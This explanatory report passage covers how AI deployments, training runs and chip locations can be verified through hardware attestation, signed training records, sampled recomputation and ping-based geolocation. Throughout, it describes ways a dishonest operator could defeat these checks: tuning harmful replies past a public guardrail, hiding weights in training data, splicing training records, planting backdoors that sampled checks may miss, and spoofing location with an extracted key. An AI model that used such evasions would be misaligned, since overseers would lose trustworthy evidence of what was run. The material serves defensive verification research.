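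Finally, the customer has to compare the measurements with the correct values, which come from a list that Lucid publishes. Following the whole guide confirms that a genuine chip ran software that Lucid approves of, but the guide warns that users are trusting the list for what that software does. They could do without the list only if they could read the source code and reproduce the build.

The guide also warns that a quote describes a single moment, but passports are valid for 30 days by default. A 30-day passport issued for Prime Intellect's DeepSeek service on 1 November would have been valid before, during and after the intruder's swap. Cohere's attestation tokens, by comparison, last only a few minutes. Customers can choose a shorter period or request fresh evidence, and Lucid advises them to verify repeatedly.

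A dishonest website could also copy a genuine passport from another site and display it, because the published format has no field for a web address or for the server's connection key. The signature, the quote and the expiry date would all pass. A visitor who knew which application name to expect might notice the copy.

Most visitors will see only a banner with a tick and a line such as "3 Auditors Active", which any web designer could imitate. Lucid plans a browser extension that checks the underlying passport, but its documentation still lists it as "coming soon" for every browser.

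### "Partially verified" passports

Many applications send requests to a model run by another company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The application and its auditors can run in a TEE, but Lucid gets no hardware evidence about the model. Lucid therefore issues a passport marked "partially verified", with an amber badge instead of the green one. The passport names the provider and the model and links to the provider's privacy policy.

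The auditors still check what goes to the model and what comes back, and Lucid still signs a record of their decisions, but the passport can't show that the provider kept the prompts secret or used the named model. If an application had been using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through Prime Intellect in November, its passport would still have listed that model while the altered copy generated the responses.

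Lucid also grades each component by the evidence behind it:

- The highest grade requires a quote from a TEE.
- The middle grade requires a certificate that identifies the server and an encrypted connection to it.
- The lowest grade requires only an API key, the password that a program uses to access a service.

These grades are more informative than one badge. For example, an application could run its privacy filter in a TEE but still send every prompt to a model with the lowest grade.

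### A check can run and still miss harm

Lucid's home page invites developers to deploy AI and "Prove it's safe". Lucid's passport lists the safety checks and their status, such as "active", but has no field for how often the checks work.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a claim can be trusted. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves and the open-source agent OpenClaw to build a system for proving that an agent's reply passed through a particular guardrail, a program that blocks harmful requests or replies.

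The enclave first loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. It then loads the developer's private agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. For each request x and reply r, the enclave signs:

attestation = Sign(platform key, measurement, H(x, r))

A user who has the public program can compute its expected measurement and check the signature. Jin and colleagues tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail (10 attempts), a byte of the attestation (100 attempts) or the reply (100 attempts), and the check detected all of them. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

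The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. One used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On examples from ToxicChat, it caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were safe. Every unsafe message it missed could still come with a valid attestation. A second guardrail, which checked facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements.

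A dishonest developer could get more harmful replies past the guardrail than these averages suggest. The guardrail has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, so the developer can practise against a private copy until harmful replies get through. The private agent might also attack the guardrail from inside the enclave if the public program lets it run commands. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only written instructions from the developer, not executable code.

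Another weak point in their experiment was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, reached through OpenRouter, instead of in the enclave. The attestation covers the code that sent the question to Llama Guard, but not the model that answered it. The enclave can confirm that it reached OpenRouter, but a provider behind OpenRouter could still run an altered model. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust such services.

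They conclude that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They want researchers to agree on which guardrails are good enough, since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code. A passport could help by listing each check's miss rate and the test used to measure it.

### Certificates for finished work

Lucid's passport covers an application that is still running. The developer and the institute need a record of a finished job, which EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute offers. EQTY Lab (2024) announced it as a "notary" that uses Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to record all the data and code in an AI job. A "governance gate" stops the job if it breaks a required rule. If the job complies, the customer gets a certificate that anyone can check in a browser.

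Hedera (2024), which runs a public ledger, explains that EQTY Lab combines the attestations from each step into one list and records it on the ledger with a timestamp. If someone later discovers a flaw in the chip, the timestamp shows which attestations were recorded before the discovery. Those may still be trustworthy, although an attacker may have known about the flaw before it became public.

In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, EQTY Lab's Tina Morrison shows the recorded history of MindEye 2, a medical-imaging example involving brain-computer interfaces. The record let EQTY Lab verify the model's test results without rerunning the tests, and it described the data and the model without containing them. Morrison puts the computing overhead at 10%.

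EQTY Lab (2026) has since announced a product that monitors AI agents from a separate processor in the server. This processor signs its own records, and the agent's software can't reach it. Most public information about these products comes from the company and its partners, and none of it includes an attack test like the one Jin and colleagues ran.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a similar certificate more completely, and its code is public. An SGX enclave called the controller generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in its quote. It then starts a confidential virtual machine, which can use a GPU. The model's owner sends the controller the model, the data and a test program. The program runs without a network connection, and the controller uses its private key to sign hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The certificate also includes an estimate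 of the energy used and evidence about the machine's location.

Because the quote authenticates the key, anyone can check the certificate after the enclave has shut down. For example, Akkus and Rimac certified the score of a small language model, SmolLM-135M, on the science test GPQA. The job took about 65 minutes and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. They also certified datasets and software, such as a Linux build for the Raspberry Pi.

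The system would need changes before the three parties could use it. Currently, one owner uploads everything, but the developer and the institute each need to send their own secret. The test program also has to be public, so the institute would have to keep its secrets in the questions rather than the code. The prototype uses Microsoft's attestation service, criticised above for being closed, but the design also works with the chip makers' own procedures.

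### Open formats for signed software and models

Several open formats cover what happens before a model runs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that turns source code into software. The current grades, in SLSA's *Build*, are:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how somebody built the software.
- Level 2 requires the build service to sign that record.
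- Level 3 requires a build service with protection against tampering during the build.

Lucid's level 4, which is for fully reproducible builds, comes from an older version of SLSA. A reader who sees it in a passport should ask for evidence that somebody has reproduced the build. The reader also can't tell from the level which file to check, because SLSA recommends a format for build records but doesn't require it. Hedera describes Verifiable Compute as a level 3 system. That level is about how hard the system is to tamper with, not whether a model is safe.

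Akkus and Rimac explain that a related framework, in-toto, lets a project specify who may carry out each step from source code to finished product. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing a list of the hashes of every file in a model. A customer can use this list to confirm that the downloaded weights are the ones the developer published.

These formats work on ordinary computers, so they are easier to adopt than TEEs. They don't record what a host does with the software or model afterwards. For example, the host in the three-party test could download correctly signed weights and then load different ones. A quote covers that later stage, and is more useful if signed records show where the measured software came from.

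| Record | What it covers | Who signs it | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekadir and colleagues' model passport | A model's development | No signature specified | None |
| Kalokyri and colleagues' AI Model Passport | A model's development, with checksums | No signature described | None |
| Lucid's AI Passport | A running application | Lucid | TEE quote, but none for outside models |
| EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute | The data and code in a job | EQTY Lab's notary system | Intel and NVIDIA |
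| Akkus and Rimac's certificate | One finished computation | A key made inside an enclave | SGX quote |
| SLSA build record | How somebody built a piece of software | The build service, from level 2 | None required |
| OpenSSF model signature | The files of a model | Usually the developer | None required |

### A sample passport for the three-party test

A passport for the three parties could combine the certificate design of Akkus and Rimac with the safeguards from the joint test. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

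| Field | Sample value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job | Safety test, run 2 of 3 | Find runs 1 and 3 in the log |
| 2. Approvals | Signatures of the developer and the institute on the job's description | Use each party's public key |
| 3. Weights | 7f3a…91 | Compare with the hash the developer published |
| 4. Test code | 5d18…e7 | Compare with the code both sides approved |
| 5. Questions | H(r, questions) = c04e…2b | Recompute it, if given r and the questions |
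| 6. TEE software | Measurement b82c…40 | Rebuild the software from its source code |
| 7. CPU quote | AMD SEV-SNP, containing H(nonce, job key) | Follow the certificates to AMD, and check the firmware and debugging settings |
| 8. GPU report | NVIDIA H100, same nonce | Follow the certificates to NVIDIA |
| 9. Result | 412 acceptable replies out of 500 | Confirm that field 10 covers it |
| 10. Job signature | Made with the job key, over fields 1 to 9 | Use the job's public key |
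| 11. Log entry | Number 88214, 3 December 2026, 14:05 | Confirm that the log contains this passport |

The CPU quote (field 7) is the best place to start, because most of the other fields depend on it. It shows that a genuine AMD chip started the software with measurement b82c…40 and that this software holds the job key. The reader should have the full evidence behind fields 7 and 8, not just a statement that somebody else checked it.

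Someone also has to match the measurement to source code that reviewers have read. The code should show that the program itself computes the hashes of the weights, test code and questions it loads, signs only the result of that run, and gets the GPU report from the GPU it uses.

The job signature extends the chip's guarantee to the rest of the passport. If the host changed the score from 412 to 480, the signature check would fail. If the host signed the false score with a new key, that key would not match the hash in the quote. If somebody had loaded the wrong weights, as happened at Prime Intellect, the signature would be valid but field 3 would not match the developer's published hash.

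Different readers can check different fields. A customer can compare the hash of the weights with the published one but can't recompute the hash without the weights. Only the institute, or an auditor it trusts, can check field 5. If the institute publishes the questions and the random number r, anyone can check which questions it used.

The nonce proves freshness only to the institute, which chose it. To give later readers similar assurance, the institute can compute the nonce from a new random number and the latest signed hash in the transparency log, and keep both values with the evidence. The quote must then be newer than that hash, and the log entry shows the latest time the quote could have been made.

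The sample has no expiry date because it describes a finished job, and the model's score on that run will not change. But if AMD withdraws a certificate or researchers find a flaw in the firmware, readers will have to decide whether they still trust the evidence, which depends on whether someone could have exploited the problem before 3 December.

Even a perfect passport of this kind would not show that the questions were a good test, that 412 is an acceptable score, or that the developer sells the model that was tested. The hash of the weights also does not show how the weights were produced. The developer could have trained the model on stolen data, or on an earlier test with similar questions, and every check in the table would still succeed.

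## How to show which data and code produced a model

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and the finished file doesn't record which documents produced each adjustment. Retraining the model wouldn't identify them either, because the same code and data can yield different weights on each run, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. An auditor who gets a different file has learned little. A developer can also invent a training history. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) mention a very crude forgery, in which the developer claims that training started from the finished weights. The evidence therefore has to come from a record that the developer makes during training.

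### What a training record contains

In each training step, the program takes a batch of data, computes the gradient (the direction to move each weight to reduce the model's errors) and moves the weights slightly in that direction. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that they also keep a "training transcript" with everything needed to get from one checkpoint to the next.

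| Item | Why an inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Data, in the order of use | A different order gives different weights |
| Code and settings | They determine how far each step moves the weights |
| Random seeds | They fix the starting weights and the shuffling of the data |
| Checkpoints | They let the inspector check one segment without repeating the earlier ones |
| Optimiser state | It holds running totals from past gradients, which affect the next step |
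| Hardware and software versions | Different machines round numbers differently |

The record can hold hashes of these items, with each segment tied to the last in the same way as Lucid's request records:

record i = H(record i − 1, H(weights i − 1), H(data i), H(code, settings, seeds), H(weights i))

The record should go back to the model's random starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a trust that supplies training data and wants proof that the developer used nothing else. The developer could train on privately scraped data first and then on the trust's data, and a record that began partway through training wouldn't show this. A fine-tuner's record begins at the base model, so the base model's maker has to supply the earlier part.

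The chain exposes later changes, but the developer could have made up the whole record. An inspector therefore needs hardware that signs the record as training happens, or a way to repeat parts of the training.

### Training that hardware signs

Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most server motherboards include. A TPM can store and sign measurements but, unlike a TEE, it does not encrypt memory or isolate programs.

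1. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the start-up program and critical system files.
2. AICert adds hashes of the training procedure and the data.
3. After fine-tuning, it adds the hash of the new weights.
4. The TPM signs the result, which becomes an "AI bill of materials" for the model.

AICert works on servers whose GPUs have no confidential mode, but its demonstration covers only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The demonstration also uses a virtual TPM, which is software that Microsoft provides, so the inspector has to trust Microsoft. When AICert was published, no outsider had audited it, and its makers had not tested how well it resists attack.

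Aguirre and Millet write that an inspector could use the record to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor. They acknowledge that the project does not detect poisoned data. The signature proves only which data was used, so somebody still has to examine the data.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, attest training inside a TEE, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the training program reads them from an ordinary disk in random order. The host could let the program hash an honest copy and then swap the files. To prevent this, the program hashes each record at the moment it uses it, and multiplies the hashes together:

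dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record N, N), modulo a large prime

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading the records in random order does not change the final value. Each hash also includes the record's position, so the host can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 12.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. Training took 401 minutes without this hashing and 425 with it. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing it and the model took about two seconds. These added times are small, but GPT-2 has only 124 million weights and they trained it on one GPU. They leave training across many machines to future work, although developers train their largest models that way.

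*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a design for whole data centres called hardware-backed workload certificates. Secure boot guarantees that approved system software is running on the chips. The operator declares whether each job is training or inference, and which memory locations will hold the weights and data. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data moving between chips, then signs a certificate or logs the data for a later check.

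The software can't assume that the files going in are the training data and the file coming out is the model, because an operator could hide forbidden weights in a harmless-looking output or generate training data inside the cluster. Data moving between chips gives some clues, since chips that train a model together regularly combine their updates.

An operator could also add chips that lack the approved software and pass data through them unlogged. Chips would therefore have to show each other certificates before working together. Each chip would also count the certificates it issued, so that deleted ones could be detected. The design had not been built when Baker and colleagues published it. They list its central task, recognising the weights and data even when an operator disguises them, as an open problem.

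### Repeating a random sample of the training

An inspector can also test a record without a signature from the training machine. The inspector picks segments of the run at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating whole runs would be impractical because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a government would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

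Shavit also proposes tying the training record to real chips. A chip's firmware would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the operator would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could load harmless weights just before the hash was saved.

The number of segments to check follows from a short calculation. If a share f of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

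chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, the inspector has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false segment.

| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The length of the run hardly affects the chance of catching fraud. Three hundred checks cover 3% of a run with 10,000 segments and 0.03% of a run with a million, but the chance of catching fraud in 1% of the segments is about 95% in both.

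The formula assumes the operator hands over the hashes of all its checkpoints before learning which segments the inspector will choose. It also assumes the inspector detects every false segment it checks. If the inspector detects only half of them, f is effectively 0.5%, and 300 checks find at least one false segment 78% of the time.

### Proof-of-learning and its successors

Checking training by recomputing a sample of its steps began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that developers save checkpoints to prove they did the training, since a thief who took only the finished weights would have no checkpoints. The paper argues that faking this proof would take a thief as much work as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes fakes that take much less work than earlier ones and succeed across different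 settings of the check. It concludes that nobody can design a provably robust check without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises its weights.

Choi and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the operator did train the model but wants to lie about the data and may spend a lot of computing power to do so. The operator might start from weights that are already close to the finished ones and claim they were random, or construct data that push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues make both attacks harder by having the operator commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

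They also found a test that takes so little compute that an inspector can apply it to every segment. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. The inspector measures how much the model improved during a segment on passages it never saw, and finds the level that the worst 10% fall below. If the operator trained on everything it declared, very few of the declared passages should fall below that level. If 4% do, the operator skipped at most about 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, of the segment.

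The effect appeared in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. Such checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. But they will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents, and the inspector needs access to the data and weights.

### Checking a few layers at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check fine-tuning without access to the model. AFTUNE repeats the sampled work in a CPU TEE on the provider's premises. A large model does not fit in that TEE, which had 16 gigabytes of memory in the paper's tests, so AFTUNE divides the work by layer as well as by training step. Data pass through a model's layers one after another, and gradients pass back in the opposite direction, so a block can cover just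 a few neighbouring layers, such as four layers over eight training steps.

1. During training, the provider saves the values that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer their hashes.
2. After training, the customer chooses blocks to check.
3. The TEE loads a block's saved inputs and confirms that they match the hashes.
4. It repeats the block's calculations, compares them with the saved outputs, and tells the customer whether they agree.

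Each block's output is the next block's input, so a false value has to appear in a neighbouring block too or cause a mismatch. The chain ends at values the customer can trust, which are their own data and a base-model hash that the provider published before the contract.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues measured these costs for fine-tuning on 2,048 samples:

| Model | Block | Training time | Data saved | Time to prepare and check one block |
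|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 62.8 s → 76.1 s (+21%) | 146 GB | 15 s + 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 62.8 s → 74.0 s (+18%) | 131 GB | 25 s + 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 114.9 s → 134.9 s (+17%) | 206 GB | 28 s + 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 114.9 s → 128.1 s (+11%) | 179 GB | 40 s + 122 s |

These runs used SGD, a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the slowdown for Llama in the first row rose from 21% to 33%, and the saved data grew to 207 gigabytes. Storage also grows with the length of training. At the first row's rate, 100,000 samples would take up about seven terabytes.

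Fine-tuning on confidential GPUs adds roughly as much overhead as AFTUNE, judging by Verma and Drean's measurements. AFTUNE's main advantage is that it works with GPUs and other accelerators that have no TEE. But a customer who checks only a sample of the blocks may miss cheating, and the chance of catching it depends heavily on the type of cheating. If a provider skips a quarter of the training steps, so many blocks are affected that checking 5% of them catches it 87% of the time. Altering a tenth of the weights in one place may affect only one block, in which case checking half the blocks catches it only half the time. Planting a backdoor can therefore be much harder to detect than skipping work to save money.

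### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. A GPU splits large sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips or software versions may combine the parts in different orders. The resulting small differences accumulate over many training steps.

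An honest repeat can therefore produce weights with a completely different hash, so the inspector has to compare the weights themselves and allow some error. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the repeated and declared checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the result is below a threshold. Honest operators fail if the threshold is too low, and dishonest ones can hide changes if it is too high.

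Jin, Zhang and colleagues studied whether an attacker could disguise changes as rounding errors. Planting a backdoor in the weights during training required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Checks on a model's replies were less secure, because in bfloat16 changes small enough to pass as rounding errors could alter a reply. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, clearly below the changes needed to alter a reply, but each number takes twice the memory. An operator can also remove much of the variation in rounding by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of calculations.

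### Records built to pass the checks

An operator who knows how the inspector samples segments can design a false record to avoid detection. For example, the operator can join the records of two training runs. Only the segment at the join is false, so checking 300 random segments out of 10,000 has only a 3% chance of finding it. A better defence is to run a test that takes little compute, such as the one for recently seen text, on every segment.

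Baker and colleagues describe an attack that would survive even a complete repeat of the training. The operator hides the finished weights in the "training data" and submits code that copies them into place. The inspector runs the code and gets exactly the declared result. To rule this out, the inspector can require every update to have the usual form:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

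Here u must be a short, simple function, and each gradient must come from the model's errors on the declared data. The inspector can also compute the gradients with its own code instead of the operator's. The code that calculates the model's errors is harder to restrict, so it needs closer inspection.

Some honest training also breaks the assumptions behind these defences. In reinforcement learning, a model often generates its own training data as it learns, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but they describe all these defences as heuristics that a new attack might defeat.

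### Proving one fact about the data or model

A regulator may want to know only what share of a medical dataset came from women, or how well the model scored on a standard test, rather than the model's whole history. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses an Intel SGX enclave to compute such a fact and sign it together with the hash of the data, much as Schnabl and colleagues do with a test score.

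A reader can join several attestations by matching their hashes. Suppose one shows that dataset A is 48% female, another that model B was trained on dataset A, and a third that model B answered 81% of test C correctly. The reader then knows that a model with that score was trained on data that is 48% female, without having seen the data or the model. The reader must also know what each measured program computes, so Duddu and colleagues have a trusted party certify which program may attest to which fact.

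Attesting the distribution of race and sex in two datasets added 0.4% and 2% to the running time, and attesting training or accuracy added less than 0.4%. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 15 million weights. Attesting a single answer added much more, between 40% and almost 4,000%, because signing took longer than computing many of the answers. Duddu and colleagues reduced this overhead by having the chip attest a signing key once and using that key to sign each answer. Their table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table imply 17% to 117%.

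Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to language models on a confidential GPU. Attesting Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU added about 12 seconds to an eight-minute test, or a minute if the questions were on an untrusted disk. Summarising one attribute of all of BookCorpus from disk took 577 minutes instead of 332, but an owner has to do this only once per dataset. They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, treating the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit and leaving out physical attacks.

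### True records of bad data

Attestation also can't show that the data are accurate. If somebody entered the wrong sex for half the patients, the enclave will still count the wrong entries and sign the total. Duddu and colleagues therefore combine attestations with certificates from outside organisations that have examined the dataset and vouch for its origin or quality.

A dishonest developer might also disguise harmful data, for example by rewriting biological sequences so that they look like something else. The record would contain the correct hash of the disguised file, and every segment would pass recomputation. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to examine the contents:

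- An inspector can compare the frequencies of words or symbols with those in ordinary data of the declared type.
- The developer can show where a random sample of the data came from, such as its position in a public dataset.
- The inspector can test whether an existing model predicts the data about as well as it predicts ordinary text.
- An AI model can read the data and look for anything suspicious.

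All of these checks can run inside a TEE, so the inspector doesn't need to see the data. None is reliable on its own, because unusual data may have an innocent explanation and the creator of a public dataset may have hidden something in it. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing the files securely so that inspectors can examine them again when methods improve, which might deter a developer who expects to pass today's checks.

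The institute could use the same approach to check whether the developer trained on its old questions. A program in a TEE could search the recorded training data for them and attest the number of matches. A search for exact copies would miss reworded questions, so the program would also have to look for passages with the same meaning. Both sides would have to agree on what counts as a match.

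## How to check where a chip is

A quote shows what software a chip started, but nothing in it depends on where the chip is. If the host moved its server from Frankfurt to Shanghai, the chip would still sign the same measurements with the same key. A program inside the TEE could report a location, but it would have to get that location from the host's network or a receiver the host controls.

### Data residency and smuggled chips

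Data-residency rules require personal data, such as hospital records, to stay within a country or region. They could cover the institute's questions, and an export licence could cover the developer's weights.

Governments face this problem on a larger scale. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip sold abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the true number, because estimates have to be built from the cases that came to light.

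Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are moving systems with NVIDIA chips.

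### Timing a signed reply

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to time how long a chip takes to answer messages from landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations.

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
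2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.

Suppose the chip is at distance d and signals travel at speed v. The round trip takes t = 2d/v + w, where w is any time lost to detours, queues and signing. Since w can't be negative:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

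Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark after 6 milliseconds, the signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. A cheater might use a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious estimate should use that speed.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, over fibre | Farthest at the speed of light |
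|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is over 2,000 km away. Even at the speed of light, a round trip that far would take more than 13 milliseconds.

Data residency is often harder to check. A circle of 600 km radius around Frankfurt includes Paris, Prague and Zurich, so the same reply would not show that a server was in Germany, or even in the European Union. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. According to research cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

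### Why delay can't bring a chip closer

An operator can delay a reply, which increases t and makes the circle larger, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Relaying the message doesn't help either. If a computer in Singapore forwards the nonce to a chip in Shanghai, the time the landmark measures includes the whole journey.

Slow networks can make a correctly located chip look too far away, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. *AI Compute Governance* works through several examples of the method and identifies frequent false alarms as a problem. The landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, since every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance and the fastest gives the tightest one.

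This protection applies only if the system uses each delay as an upper limit on the chip's distance. Some systems instead estimate the distance from each delay and calculate the most likely location, which is more precise when nobody manipulates the delays. A cheater could then shift the calculated location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others.

The method also fails if someone extracts the private key from the chip, because the landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the key. They could put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip ran in Shanghai.

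For the three-party test, the landmark could sign a statement containing the nonce, the chip's public key, the round-trip time and the date. The parties could then add this statement to the AI passport. The key would have to match the one used to verify the passport's GPU report. Otherwise, the host could have a different GPU answer the landmark.

### Chip registries

Knowing that a chip is near Singapore is useful only if someone knows where it should be. A chip registry is a central list of chips, their owners and their approved locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining a registry with delay-based checks. Owners would have to report sales and moves, or a lawful resale would look the same as a diversion.

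A registry also helps when a chip stops replying. Smugglers can disconnect a chip from the internet so that no landmark can time its replies. But if the registry lists the chip as running in Malaysia, officials can ask the owner to produce it.

### Recognising a GPU without a key

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical quirks, so that a stolen key is useless. A program makes the GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter, and each processor records the values it reads. Small manufacturing differences affect which processor reaches the counter first, so the pattern of recorded values differs from one GPU to another.

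A random number called the seed sets which threads take part and how long they wait, and each seed produces a different pattern. The manufacturer or inspector would record every GPU's patterns for many seeds before sale. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the pattern with the recorded ones. It would use each seed only once so that an operator couldn't replay an old answer.

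Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200s and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of the ten runs as the registered record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match of two runs.

The 100% means the method always picked the right GPU out of 24, where guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. Errors would probably be more common among 100,000 GPUs, because more of them would resemble each other. The program always chose the closest registered match, and every GPU in the test was registered, so the result does not show how well the method would reject an unknown GPU or a software imitation. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the patterns survive transport,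 ageing and temperature changes.

Timing may be a more serious obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to subtract this from the total to find the travel time. An operator who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km over fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that the scheme is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the GPU quickly enough.

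Registration would also add about 12 hours per GPU before sale. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, and each GPU would do eight runs per seed to produce its record.

### CSET's assessment

The most detailed assessment of these options is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only two methods pass: physical inspection and the delay-based check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and guesses based on network connections all fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

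CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and delay-based checks. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner in an interview that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because the delay alone doesn't show why a reply was late.

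IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments differ partly because of the design. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET found that signing replies in ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure. Signing in new hardware is the most secure but doesn't cover chips already sold. CSET recommends signing in firmware as a compromise, with 39 to 500 landmarks around the world.

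CSET expects the checks to help enforcement because late or missing replies would give investigators leads and smugglers would have to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET warns that the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, first let companies try different methods and decide later whether to require a particular one. One body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, and a certified third party should run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

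### The Chip Security Act

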